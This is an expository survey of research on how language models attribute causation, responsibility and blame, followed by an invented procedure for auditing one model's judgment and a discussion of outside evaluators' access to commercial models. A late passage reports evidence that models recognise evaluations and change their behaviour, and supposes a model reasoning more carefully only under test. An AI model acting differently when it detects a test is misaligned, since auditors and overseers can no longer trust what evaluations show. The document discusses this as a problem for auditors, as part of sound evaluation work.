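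The researchers compared the ratings with seven formulas. Three use only the contestant's own force, strength or effort. Another three use the chance that a different level of effort would have changed the result, calculated for the contestant, the partner or both. The seventh averages the effort formula and the formula that covers both contestants.

Here is how some of them work in an invented case where the box weighs 5 and the pair fails to lift it:

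| | Stronger contestant | Weaker contestant |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 8 | 4 |
| Effort | 25% | 50% |
| Force | 2 | 2 |
| Blame by force | equal | equal |
| Blame by effort (1 − effort) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Chance that trying harder would have lifted the box | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Blame by both contestants' chances | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Blame by the seventh formula | 0.71 | 0.42 |

We get the 0.84 by holding the weaker contestant's force at 2 and treating every effort level above 25% as equally likely for the stronger one. The box rises if the stronger contestant's effort is at least 38%, which is true of 84% of those levels. The formula for both contestants' chances averages 0.84 with 0.48 (1 − 0.52), the chance that the partner could not have changed the result, to give 0.66.

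People's ratings followed the seventh formula closely, with correlations of 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. When two contestants exerted equal force, people blamed the stronger one more for not trying, while the GPT models blamed both about equally. When both made the same effort, people blamed them about equally, while the models blamed the weaker one more. Across failures and successes combined, the force formula described the models best.

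| | Failures: correlation with people | Failures: with the force formula | Successes: correlation with people | Successes: with the force formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.11 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

For successes, all three models' ratings were closer to people's than to the force formula's, so the evidence that the models judged differently from people comes mainly from failures.

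In *Actual or counterfactual?*, the same team (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues) extended the comparison to ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Force best fitted the ratings of seven models, including all four Llama models. Even the smallest models gave credit for successes much as people did. Within each company's range, larger models assigned blame for failures more as people do, but force usually still fitted their ratings best.

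These results could mean that the models made little use of counterfactuals. A judge can give credit for a team's success by looking only at what each person contributed, but what each person could have added matters more when the team fails. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the models may be worse at imagining how more effort would have turned a failure into a success than how less effort would have turned a success into a failure.

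But the models may have been following a different standard. Some theories of causation are based on the process that actually produced an outcome, and force is a natural measure of someone's part in that process. Xiang and colleagues also suggest that people value effort because it shows a willingness to cooperate, which a model trained on internet text might not learn to value in the same way. In a second experiment, which involved awarding bonuses, the three GPT models again based their decisions on force, while people based theirs almost entirely on effort.

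The format may also have affected the ratings. The researchers calculated each rating from the probabilities the model gave to the numbers 0 to 10 as its immediate reply, so the model couldn't work through the alternatives first. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers didn't ask them whether the box would have risen if one contestant had tried harder. The answers would have helped show whether the models couldn't work out the alternatives or left them out of their ratings.

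### From a habit to a disease to a lost kidney

In medicine, responsibility for a habit can differ from responsibility for the illness that follows. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) describes two patients who need the same donated kidney. Patient A has no unhealthy habits, while patient B drank heavily, smoked, used drugs or ate badly. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, and compared their answers with those of people in an earlier study.

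On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated patient B's responsibility for the habit at 4.43 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. Without reasoning, the models rated B's responsibility for the disease lower than people did, and responsibility for losing the transplant lower still. With reasoning, their ratings on both were close to people's. Reasoning raised the ratings in five of the seven models tested with and without it.

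The best evidence here that a causal fact affects the ratings comes from comparing diseases. Smoking contributes to the disease in the kidney and lung cancer stories, but in a story about hip replacement it only makes recovery from surgery harder and plays no part in the arthritis that damaged the hip. In the hip story, the models still rated patients as responsible for smoking, but as much less responsible for the disease. We would expect this if the rating depended on whether smoking caused the disease.

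However, the diseases also differ in how often people link them with smoking, so that association alone could produce the same pattern. A more informative test would keep the disease the same and change only whether smoking contributed to it.

Both people and models also held patient B less responsible for the disease if B had given up the habit after the diagnosis. This is harder to explain by causes alone, because quitting later cannot change what caused the disease, although continuing could make it worse. The ratings probably also reflect approval of the patient's later conduct, so an auditor should not read "responsible for the disease" as a purely causal claim.

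People and models disagreed most about who should get the kidney. In a second set of stories, 67.6% of people gave it to patient A. Models with reasoning chose A 9.4% of the time and models without it 24.7%, and most chose between the patients at random instead. On a scale from 1 to 7, the models rated the claim that deciding by patient B's habit would be unfair at 5.6, and people rated it at 3.9. When models with reasoning rated B highly responsible but still chose at random, they usually acknowledged B's responsibility in their written reasoning and then set it aside for fairness.

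Hosseini and colleagues describe the models as internally consistent but guided by different norms. That is a fair reading of the kidney choice, since someone can believe that drinking destroyed a patient's kidneys and still think both patients deserve an equal chance.

What the patient knew also affected the models' ratings more than people's. People gave similar ratings whether or not patient B could have found out about the risk. Nearly all the models rated B much less responsible, and less at fault, when B had no access to the information. Their ratings were about as low when a person or an AI system had told B that the habit was safe. The models' ratings fit Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame, which depends on what the agent believed, better than people's ratings do. But they don't fit Chockler and Halpern's definition of degree of responsibility, which ignores beliefs.

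### Omissions, and answers worked out from a theory

Omissions are a useful test because whether a failure to act counts as a cause depends heavily on norms. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) uses a story about two factory workers. Janet's job is to oil the machines. Kate works in human resources and knows how to oil them, but has no duty to. Janet forgets to oil one, Kate notices and does nothing, and the machine breaks down.

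People say that Kate's failure to oil the machine caused the breakdown. Either worker could have prevented it, so both omissions pass the but-for test. But a rule that counts only failures to do what is normally expected, like the one for the hospital with 100 doctors, would exclude Kate's. People seem to count her omission because she knew about the problem and chose to ignore it.

Zhang and colleagues' method, HCR-Reasoner, has a language model supply the facts and a fixed procedure give the verdict:

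1. The model lists the events in the story, whether they happened and in what order.
2. For each possible cause, the model determines whether it was an actual cause under Halpern and Pearl's modified definition, whether it was necessary, and whether it was sufficient by itself. It also determines whether the event broke a norm and whether an agent knowingly let a bad outcome happen.
3. The procedure combines these answers into "yes" or "no". Kate's omission was an actual cause but not sufficient by itself, because the machine would have been fine if Janet had oiled it. Kate broke no norm, but she acted knowingly, so the answer is "yes".

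Zhang and colleagues report that the method consistently brought models' verdicts closer to people's. They tested it on 1,093 questions, of which 133 came from psychology experiments. They wrote 30 more by asking about a different event in the same story, and GPT-4o produced the other 930 by rewriting stories while keeping the causal pattern and answer the same.

The test's design may account for part of the improvement. The researchers checked that their procedure gave the recorded answer to every rewritten story when given the correct facts, so a model that extracts the same facts will always get those questions right. People might have judged some of the rewritten stories differently, because a new setting can bring new norms.

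The method makes a verdict easier to audit. If the verdict is that Kate is to blame, an auditor can see whether it rests on a counterfactual, a norm or her knowledge, and can correct each one separately. But the method would not show what verdict the same model would give if someone asked it directly who caused the breakdown.

### A larger test of responsibility and blame

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive recent test, and it covers both models' verdicts and their internal states. The study put 7,639 questions, in English and Chinese, to 32 language models. Of the questions, 4,776 come from controlled stories about accidents, military strikes and similar events, and 2,863 come from rewritten posts on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly.

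In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, A or B, without knowing that workers are inside A. The platoon leader knows about them but chooses A anyway. The soldier who carries out the order also knows, and the strike injures the workers. A model rates the responsibility and blame of each of the three as "no", "low", "medium" or "high".

Two psychology experts independently rated every question, and the researchers kept only those on which the two agreed. The recorded answers therefore reflect the judgment of two experts rather than a popular consensus, and the hardest cases are probably missing.

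Grok-4.3 had the highest overall agreement with the experts, at 58%. It also had the best score on blame, 60.0%, while GPT-5-mini had the best score on responsibility, 56.9%. A program that always gave the most common answer scored about 41% on responsibility. Another program received the correct labels for the five factors described below and applied a fixed rule from attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. It scored 46.9% on blame. The closed models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were smaller versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so these companies' best models might have done better.

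Yu and colleagues also compared how models and experts ranked the people within each story, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Models did much worse when one person commanded another:

| Ranking by responsibility | No command or supervision | Chain of command |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 0.665 | 0.320 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.661 | 0.258 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.645 | 0.303 |

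A chain of command is also a causal chain, because each person's act leads to the next. The models might have misunderstood how the injury depended on each decision, or they might have understood it and disagreed with the experts about whether giving an order is worse than obeying one. We could tell these explanations apart by asking the models whether anyone would have been hurt if the platoon leader had chosen building B. The experts also agreed with each other somewhat less on these stories.

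Asking models to consider the theory explicitly made little difference. Averaged over all models and both kinds of question, agreement was 40.5% when models answered directly, 41.9% when they were asked to consider the five factors, and 43.1% when they were asked only to reason step by step.

### Probes for five factors

Yu and colleagues then looked inside five open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to read five yes-or-no facts about the person in question:

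- Intention: the person performed the act deliberately, whether or not they wanted the result.
- Voluntariness: the person acted freely rather than under orders or pressure.
- Foreknowledge: the person knew what might happen, or should have known.
- Controllability: the person had the practical means to prevent the outcome.
- Obligation: the person had a duty to prevent it.

The probes read the model's activations after it had reasoned in writing and just before it gave its verdict. For the controlled stories, the researchers trained each probe on seven kinds of event and tested it on an eighth, so a probe could not succeed by relying on details specific to drownings, for example.

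The probes detected intention and obligation most accurately, approaching 90% in the three larger models, compared with 50% for guessing. They detected foreknowledge less accurately, especially in the two smallest models. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. In most layers of the three larger models, the real probes also beat a program given only short runs of characters from the story. They did not do so consistently in the two smallest models, so the probes there may have learned little beyond the wording.

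### Edits along the probes' directions

The researchers tested whether these representations affect verdicts by pushing the activations in the direction that a probe associated with a factor. They first removed any part of that direction it shared with the probes for the other factors. Pushing towards "intended" should raise the verdict, for instance from "medium" to "high", and pushing away should lower it.

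If a model had originally answered "medium" or "low", the edit counted as a success only if pushing one way raised the verdict and pushing the other way lowered it. If the original answer was "high" or "no", the researchers tested only the direction in which it could still move. A factor passed in a given layer if the edits succeeded on significantly more than half of the questions against each of three comparisons: no edit, a random push of the same size, and a push along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

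Each layer had 50 combinations to test, covering five models, five factors and two kinds of verdict (responsibility and blame). Edits made 60% of the way through the network passed in 33 of them, compared with six at 20% and nine in the final layer. At 60% and 80%, intention and obligation passed in every model for both verdicts. Foreknowledge passed for both in the Llama models but only for responsibility in the Qwen models, and controllability passed least often.

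The size of the effects is less clear than the number of passes. A pass means only that most verdicts moved by at least one step on the four-step scale. Yu and colleagues plot the average change but don't give figures for it. The average change generally grew as they increased the strength of the edit from 1 to 16, and the main results use a strength of 8. The same strength may also be a larger change for one model than for another, because their activations differ in size.

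The significance tests treat each question as independent, although several questions often concern the same story. The evidence for a pass may therefore be weaker than it looks.

The passes could also have occurred because the probe for intention, read just before the verdict, partly detects the verdict itself. People who act deliberately usually get more blame, so the two are correlated. Pushing along the probe's direction would then raise the verdict even if the model had not used intention to reach it. Random pushes and shuffled labels don't rule this out, and removing the other four factors might not remove the verdict. Training the probes only on stories that received the same verdict would be a better control.

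Yu and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating the experiment at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes averaged 73.8% accuracy there, compared with 71.1% just before the verdict. But the effects of edits there were much less consistent and appeared mainly in the Llama models. The evidence that the edits change the verdict is therefore weaker at the end of the prompt, where the probe is less likely to be detecting a verdict the model has already reached.

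Some of the models also judged poorly before they were edited. Llama 3.2 1B agreed with the experts on only about 14% of responsibility questions, well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four answers, and its rankings were almost unrelated to theirs. Edits for intention still passed in this model. So a successful edit shows that a direction can change a verdict, but not that the unedited model uses the factor well.

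### Facts about the person and facts about the event

The five factors are mostly facts about the person being judged, such as what they knew, what they meant to do and what duties they had. Yu and colleagues treat causation as part of the story's background and do not label or probe it. Their experiments therefore don't test whether a model represents how the event came about, for example whether one cause preempted another or both were necessary for the outcome.

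For example, if a second artillery unit had been about to hit building A anyway, the platoon leader's intention, freedom, knowledge and duty would all stay the same, but the workers' injuries would no longer depend on the leader's choice in the same way. A model could represent all five facts correctly and still miss this change.

Of the factors, controllability is the closest to a fact about the event, because it concerns whether the person could have prevented the outcome. Edits to it also passed least often. This is not strong evidence that the models ignored controllability, since an edit can also fail because the probe found the wrong direction. But the study's best internal evidence concerns intention and duty, which a model could use to assign blame without working out any counterfactual about the event.

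### Unlike people, or incoherent?

None of these studies establishes whether models' judgments of responsibility rest on a coherent causal model. Showing that a model's causal beliefs conflict requires at least two causal claims, but the studies mostly collect verdicts. Verdicts also depend on norms, so two verdicts can look inconsistent even when the causal beliefs behind them are consistent.

The box-lifting game shows how an auditor could find a real inconsistency. In the invented case, the weaker contestant exerts a force of 2 and could have exerted 4. With the stronger contestant's 2, that would have been enough to lift a box that weighs 5. Suppose a model gives both contestants equal blame. We could ask whether the box would have risen if only the weaker contestant had tried as hard as possible, and then ask the same about the stronger one:

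- If the model answers "yes" both times, its answers are correct and compatible with equal blame. It may simply judge people by the force they contributed.
- If it answers "no" for the weaker contestant, it has made a causal error, whatever standard of blame it uses.
- If it answers "no" but also claims that the weaker contestant's lack of effort made the difference between success and failure, its causal answers contradict each other.

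We cannot tell which of these is true of a model by comparing its answers with people's. People can disagree with a coherent model, and their ratings may reflect factors other than causation, as in the case of the patients who gave up a habit after their diagnosis.

The studies offer little evidence on whether models are right about real causes because, as in the pond example, the stories supply most of the relevant facts. They offer more evidence that judgments depend on particular facts. Models rated patients less responsible for a disease when smoking had not caused it, and less at fault when they could not have known the risk. In small models, edits associated with intention and duty shifted the verdict. But a judge with the wrong causal model can still take knowledge, intention and duty into account, so the comparison between diseases is the most direct evidence about causal assumptions.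 To confirm what it suggests, researchers would need to change the cause of a single disease while keeping the rest of the story the same.

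## How would an audit of one such judgment be carried out?

No established standard appears to exist for auditing the causal assumptions behind a single judgment. The procedure below combines methods that researchers have so far tried separately, mostly on simpler questions. The case and its figures are invented.

A new pump delivers a painkiller into a patient's vein. Its valve is faulty, so the patient gets too much of the drug, stops breathing and suffers brain damage. Hospital rules require staff to test every new pump, but nobody tested this one. Staff also set the pump to a high rate. An insurer asks a language model who is responsible, and the model's answer is the hospital, not the supplier.

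### Writing down the rival causal graphs

The auditor starts by choosing variables: whether the valve is faulty, whether staff test the pump, whether they set a high rate, and whether the patient suffers the injury. At least three causal graphs could lie behind the verdict:

- Missed safeguard: the valve and the test both affect the injury. The faulty valve causes an overdose unless staff test the pump, because the test would reveal the fault.
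- Useless test: only the valve matters, because the test can't reveal this kind of fault.
- Wrong setting: only the rate matters, because it was high enough to injure the patient even with a sound valve.

Each graph gives a different set of answers about interventions:

| Would the patient still have suffered the injury if... | Missed safeguard | Useless test | Wrong setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| the valve had been sound? | no | no | yes |
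| staff had tested the pump? | no | yes | yes |
| staff had set a lower rate? | yes | yes | no |

If the model assumes the "wrong setting" graph, its verdict follows from the causal facts, since only the hospital's conduct made a difference. On the "missed safeguard" graph, the supplier's valve also made a difference, so clearing the supplier also requires a norm, such as holding the last party who could have caught the fault responsible. On the "useless test" graph, the hospital broke a rule, but breaking it made no difference to the outcome.

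The auditor should write down these predictions before testing anything, so that they can't later choose whichever graph fits the results. This step requires the facts of the case but no access to the model, and nothing found at this stage is evidence against the model.

### Changing one causal fact

The insurer's account doesn't state whether the test would have revealed the fault, so the model may have assumed an answer. To find out which, the auditor adds one sentence at a time to the story and asks, in separate conversations, whether the hospital is responsible and whether the supplier is. Suppose 100 runs of each question give these results:

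| Sentence added to the story | Hospital responsible | Supplier responsible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 22% |
| The test would have revealed the fault | 90% | 25% |
| The test could not have revealed the fault | 35% | 85% |
| The rate alone would have caused the injury | 97% | 4% |

Changing what the test could reveal shifts the figure for a verdict against the hospital by 55 percentage points, so the verdict depends on that fact. If the figure had stayed at 90%, the model would be holding the hospital responsible for skipping a test that could not have helped, which would count against the model. The auditor also needs a control sentence that changes only an irrelevant detail, such as how long the test takes. If the control shifts the figure just as much, the verdict depends on the wording.

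With no sentence added, the model's answers best fit the missed safeguard graph. If the model blames the hospital with probability *p*, the chance of it doing so in exactly 88 of 100 runs is proportional to *p*⁸⁸(1 − *p*)¹². This is about 2,600 times higher for *p* = 0.90 (missed safeguard) than for *p* = 0.97 (wrong setting), and the useless test graph fits far worse. If none of the graphs had fitted, the problem might have been the auditor's list of graphs rather than the model.

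If the best-fitting graph is wrong about the pump, that is evidence against the model's judgments. Engineers can check the graph by running the hospital's standard test on the faulty valve. If the test misses the fault every time, the model's judgments rely on a causal link that doesn't exist. This mistake matters because telling the model that the test misses the fault changes most of its verdicts from blaming the hospital to blaming the supplier.

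Repeated runs of one story measure only the randomness in the model's output, so the auditor should write several dozen versions with different names, drugs and phrasing. The audit requires the exact model that advised the insurer, with the same settings and hidden instructions, and permission to run it thousands of times.

### Testing coherence and varying the norm

Next, the auditor asks the model the three questions about interventions, each in a separate conversation and without the word "responsible". The answers should be "no", "no" and "yes" to match the verdicts. If the model answers that testing the pump would not have prevented the injury, no single graph accounts for both its verdicts and its causal answers, which counts against it. The auditor can also ask the model for estimates covering 100 faulty pumps and check them against Tian and Pearl's limits. A contradiction is more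 serious if it persists when the questions are reworded.

To vary the norm, the auditor rewrites the case so that the contract gives the duty of testing the pump to the supplier's technician, who skips the test. As with the rule about the merry-go-round, blame may move to the supplier, but the three causal answers should stay the same. If they change, this counts against the model. The verdict can depend on duty without being wrong, although good advice would have mentioned that it does. Neither step needs more access than the earlier ones.

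### Looking inside the model

The model's written reasoning may include the claim that a test would have caught the fault. The auditor can replace that claim with its opposite and let the model continue. If the verdict doesn't change, the stated reason probably didn't produce it. To do this, the auditor needs the raw reasoning rather than a summary, and a way to restart the model from edited text.

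The network may also represent whether a test would have prevented the injury. The auditor can look for this variable with interchange interventions, copying its state from a story in which the test could not have revealed the fault into one in which it would have. The share of verdicts against the hospital should then fall from 90% towards 35%. The controls are the same as for the pond hypothesis.

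A swap that has no effect is only weak evidence against the model, because the auditor may have looked in the wrong place. A more worrying result is that the swap works but removing the variable leaves ordinary verdicts unchanged. The search may then have created a false variable, as it apparently did for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. For this step, the auditor needs permission to read and edit activations, or company staff who will do it to the auditor's design.

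### Repeating the test on new cases

The auditor then stops revising the hypothesis and uses it to predict the model's verdicts in new cases. A lift might have a faulty brake and a missed inspection, or a school kitchen might serve a mislabelled meal without checking the ingredients. If the model blames the lift's owner equally whether or not an inspection would have revealed the fault, whatever the audit found about pumps doesn't generalise. The best predictions are of mistakes, such as a model that tends to assume safety checks work blaming the owner when the story doesn't say whether an inspection would have revealed the fault, even though it wouldn't have. The auditor needs the same access as for the original stories, plus activations if repeating the internal test.

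If the predictions hold, the auditor can tell the insurer that the model's causal answers are consistent with each other, that they include a false assumption about the test, and that the advice depended on that assumption. The insurer can then ask the model again, giving it the correct fact.

### Auditing the event instead of the model

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe the nearest existing system. It assigns responsibility when AI agents, robots and people act together and something goes wrong. It works as follows:

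1. Each participant signs every message it sends, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. The system seals the messages so that later tampering shows.
2. The operator defines the bad outcome, such as a robot coming too close to a worker.
3. The system drops any command whose effect never reached the outcome, as Billy's late rock never reached the bottle.
4. It grades the remaining events with the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. If *X* is a minimal set of events that must change together to avert the outcome, and *W* is the set of events held at their actual values, the degree of responsibility is 1/(|*X*| + |*W*|), where |*X*| is the number of events in *X*. When either of two commands would have been enough, *X* contains both and each gets 1/2.
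5. It reruns the incident without each supposed cause and discards any whose removal doesn't lower the risk of the outcome.
6. It reports separately whether each participant had a duty, whether they broke it, whether the breach made a difference, and how bad the harm was.

Du and Chen prove that the results match the NESS test in monotone models, where adding a harmful event can never prevent the outcome. All their test scenarios are monotone. In the graph where the test is useless, a report of this kind would record that the hospital broke its duty and that the breach made no difference.

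The researchers tested Audita on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems together. They measured error as the total gap between the reported and correct degrees of responsibility. Without access to the right answers to the problems, Audita had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the best rival method and 0.589 for a language model asked to name the culprit. In 95% to 98% of the failures, one model had made a mistake and another that was supposed to catch it had not, the same structure as the missed safeguard.

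Audita made no errors on simulated robot accidents with structures drawn from 42 public accident records. It assigned no blame in 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, while language-model judges named someone every time, although the prompt allowed the answer "none". An audit of the pump advice should therefore include some stories in which nobody is at fault.

The design of these comparisons favours Audita. The correct answers come from the same definition of responsibility that Audita applies, and a judge that must name one agent can't do well when two share responsibility. On another benchmark, which has only plain logs that nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for language-model judges. Du and Chen have not yet tested the system on physical robots.

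When only the standard of duty was changed and the causal facts were held fixed, who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. This is a good reason for any audit to vary norms separately from causal facts. Separating duty from causation also protects innocent participants. In 600 simulated attacks, dishonest participants made an innocent one a real cause of the harm, but Audita never found the innocent participant culpable.

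Du and Chen write that Audita "audits the event, not the model". Audita could help establish whether the skipped test contributed to the injury, but not whether the insurer's adviser assumed that it did. Auditing the adviser can reveal that assumption, but checking whether it is true requires engineers or a record like Audita's. Such records also have gaps. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded channel, an average of 0.157 of responsibility became invisible.

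### Building around an explicit causal model

Developers can build a system around an explicit causal model, so that auditors don't have to infer an implicit one. If the insurer's adviser had to reason from a written graph, anyone could see the arrow from the test to the injury and dispute it. The auditor would still have to check whether the arrow was right and whether the advice depended on it.

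Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, give evidence that a correct graph isn't enough. They tested language-model agents on simulated household tasks and on customer service for a shop:

| | Household tasks completed | Shop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8% | 38.1% |
| World model based on observed sequences | 37.3% | 33.3% |
| True causal graph supplied | 42.5% | 52.4% |
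| Song and Cai's method | 49.6% | 54.9% |

Song and Cai's method infers a graph from what happens after the agent acts, then checks each proposed action against it. Giving the agent the true graph helped in the shop but made almost no difference in the household tasks. In a separate test where the agent had the true graph throughout, highlighting its current goal raised its success rate from 45% to 75%. Song and Cai describe such results as diagnostic comparisons rather than precise rankings, but the results still suggest that an agent can have the right graph and fail to use it.

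The inferred graph may also be wrong. The method keeps an arrow after a single successful check, so it can include a false one, which was the problem in the pump case. Song and Cai's guarantee limits only the chance of missing a real arrow.

Errors in an explicit world model are especially serious when a system relies on that model to approve actions. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) used deliberately difficult scripts to test two models that predict the results of computer commands. Both models tended to predict success and to miss errors and timeouts.

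*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that is only partly explicit. A neural network estimates how likely statements are to be true, and its training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. A readable program controls how the estimates are used, and withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of harm too much. An auditor could inspect that rule and any intermediate statements the system gives as its explanation. But the estimates still come from a neural network, whose causal assumptions would need the same tests as those of the insurer's adviser.

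### Who chooses the variables?

The pump audit includes the hospital's test but not any test at the supplier's factory. If the supplier also skipped a test that would have revealed the fault, omitting that test from the model makes the hospital look like the only party that could have prevented the injury. The hospital's lawyers would want the factory test included, and the supplier's would object. Audita has a similar weakness, because the operator who defines the bad outcome may be one of the parties in dispute.

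One remedy is to ask both sides which variables matter, and to ask the AI system the same open question before showing it any list. The auditor can then run the audit with each set of variables. If the conclusion changes, the auditor should report that, because the dispute is then partly about which variables belong in the causal model.

### Models that recognise a test

Hundreds of nearly identical stories about pumps, each ending with a question about blame, don't look like ordinary work, so a model could recognise them as a test. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also reports that test awareness affected model behaviour in the organisation's earlier work with OpenAI. A model that analysed causation more carefully when it detected signs of a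 test would do better in the audit than it did for the insurer.

The auditor can make the test less obvious by changing only one fact in the insurer's complete file and mixing the test requests with unrelated work. The unchanged file should produce the original advice about as often as before. The auditor can also search the model's raw reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare the verdicts from responses that contain them with the verdicts from those that don't, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

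### What can outside evaluators see?

For a commercial model, much of the procedure depends on what the developer allows. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started receiving "employee-like access". That phrase alone does not establish that METR can read or edit activations.

Even when an auditor has access, the public may not be able to check the findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. If a developer redacted the internal evidence in the pump audit, readers would have to trust the auditor's description of it.

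In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire will analyse model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of its findings. METR can sample output from saved versions of a model and read records of its training and monitoring. Apollo Research gets selected models, saved versions and training data. Permission to generate text from a saved model does not necessarily include permission to edit its activations.

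Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a few models, including their raw reasoning, and says this is not comparable to the access an employee would have. Transluce can run some of its own tests, and these might be enough for the behavioural part of the pump audit. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions. However, Transluce can disclose whether these restrictions affected its conclusions. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised.

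Access to raw reasoning is better established. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided it for their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Without a developer's permission, auditors can edit activations only in models with publicly available weights. Anyone with enough computing power could run the whole audit on those models.
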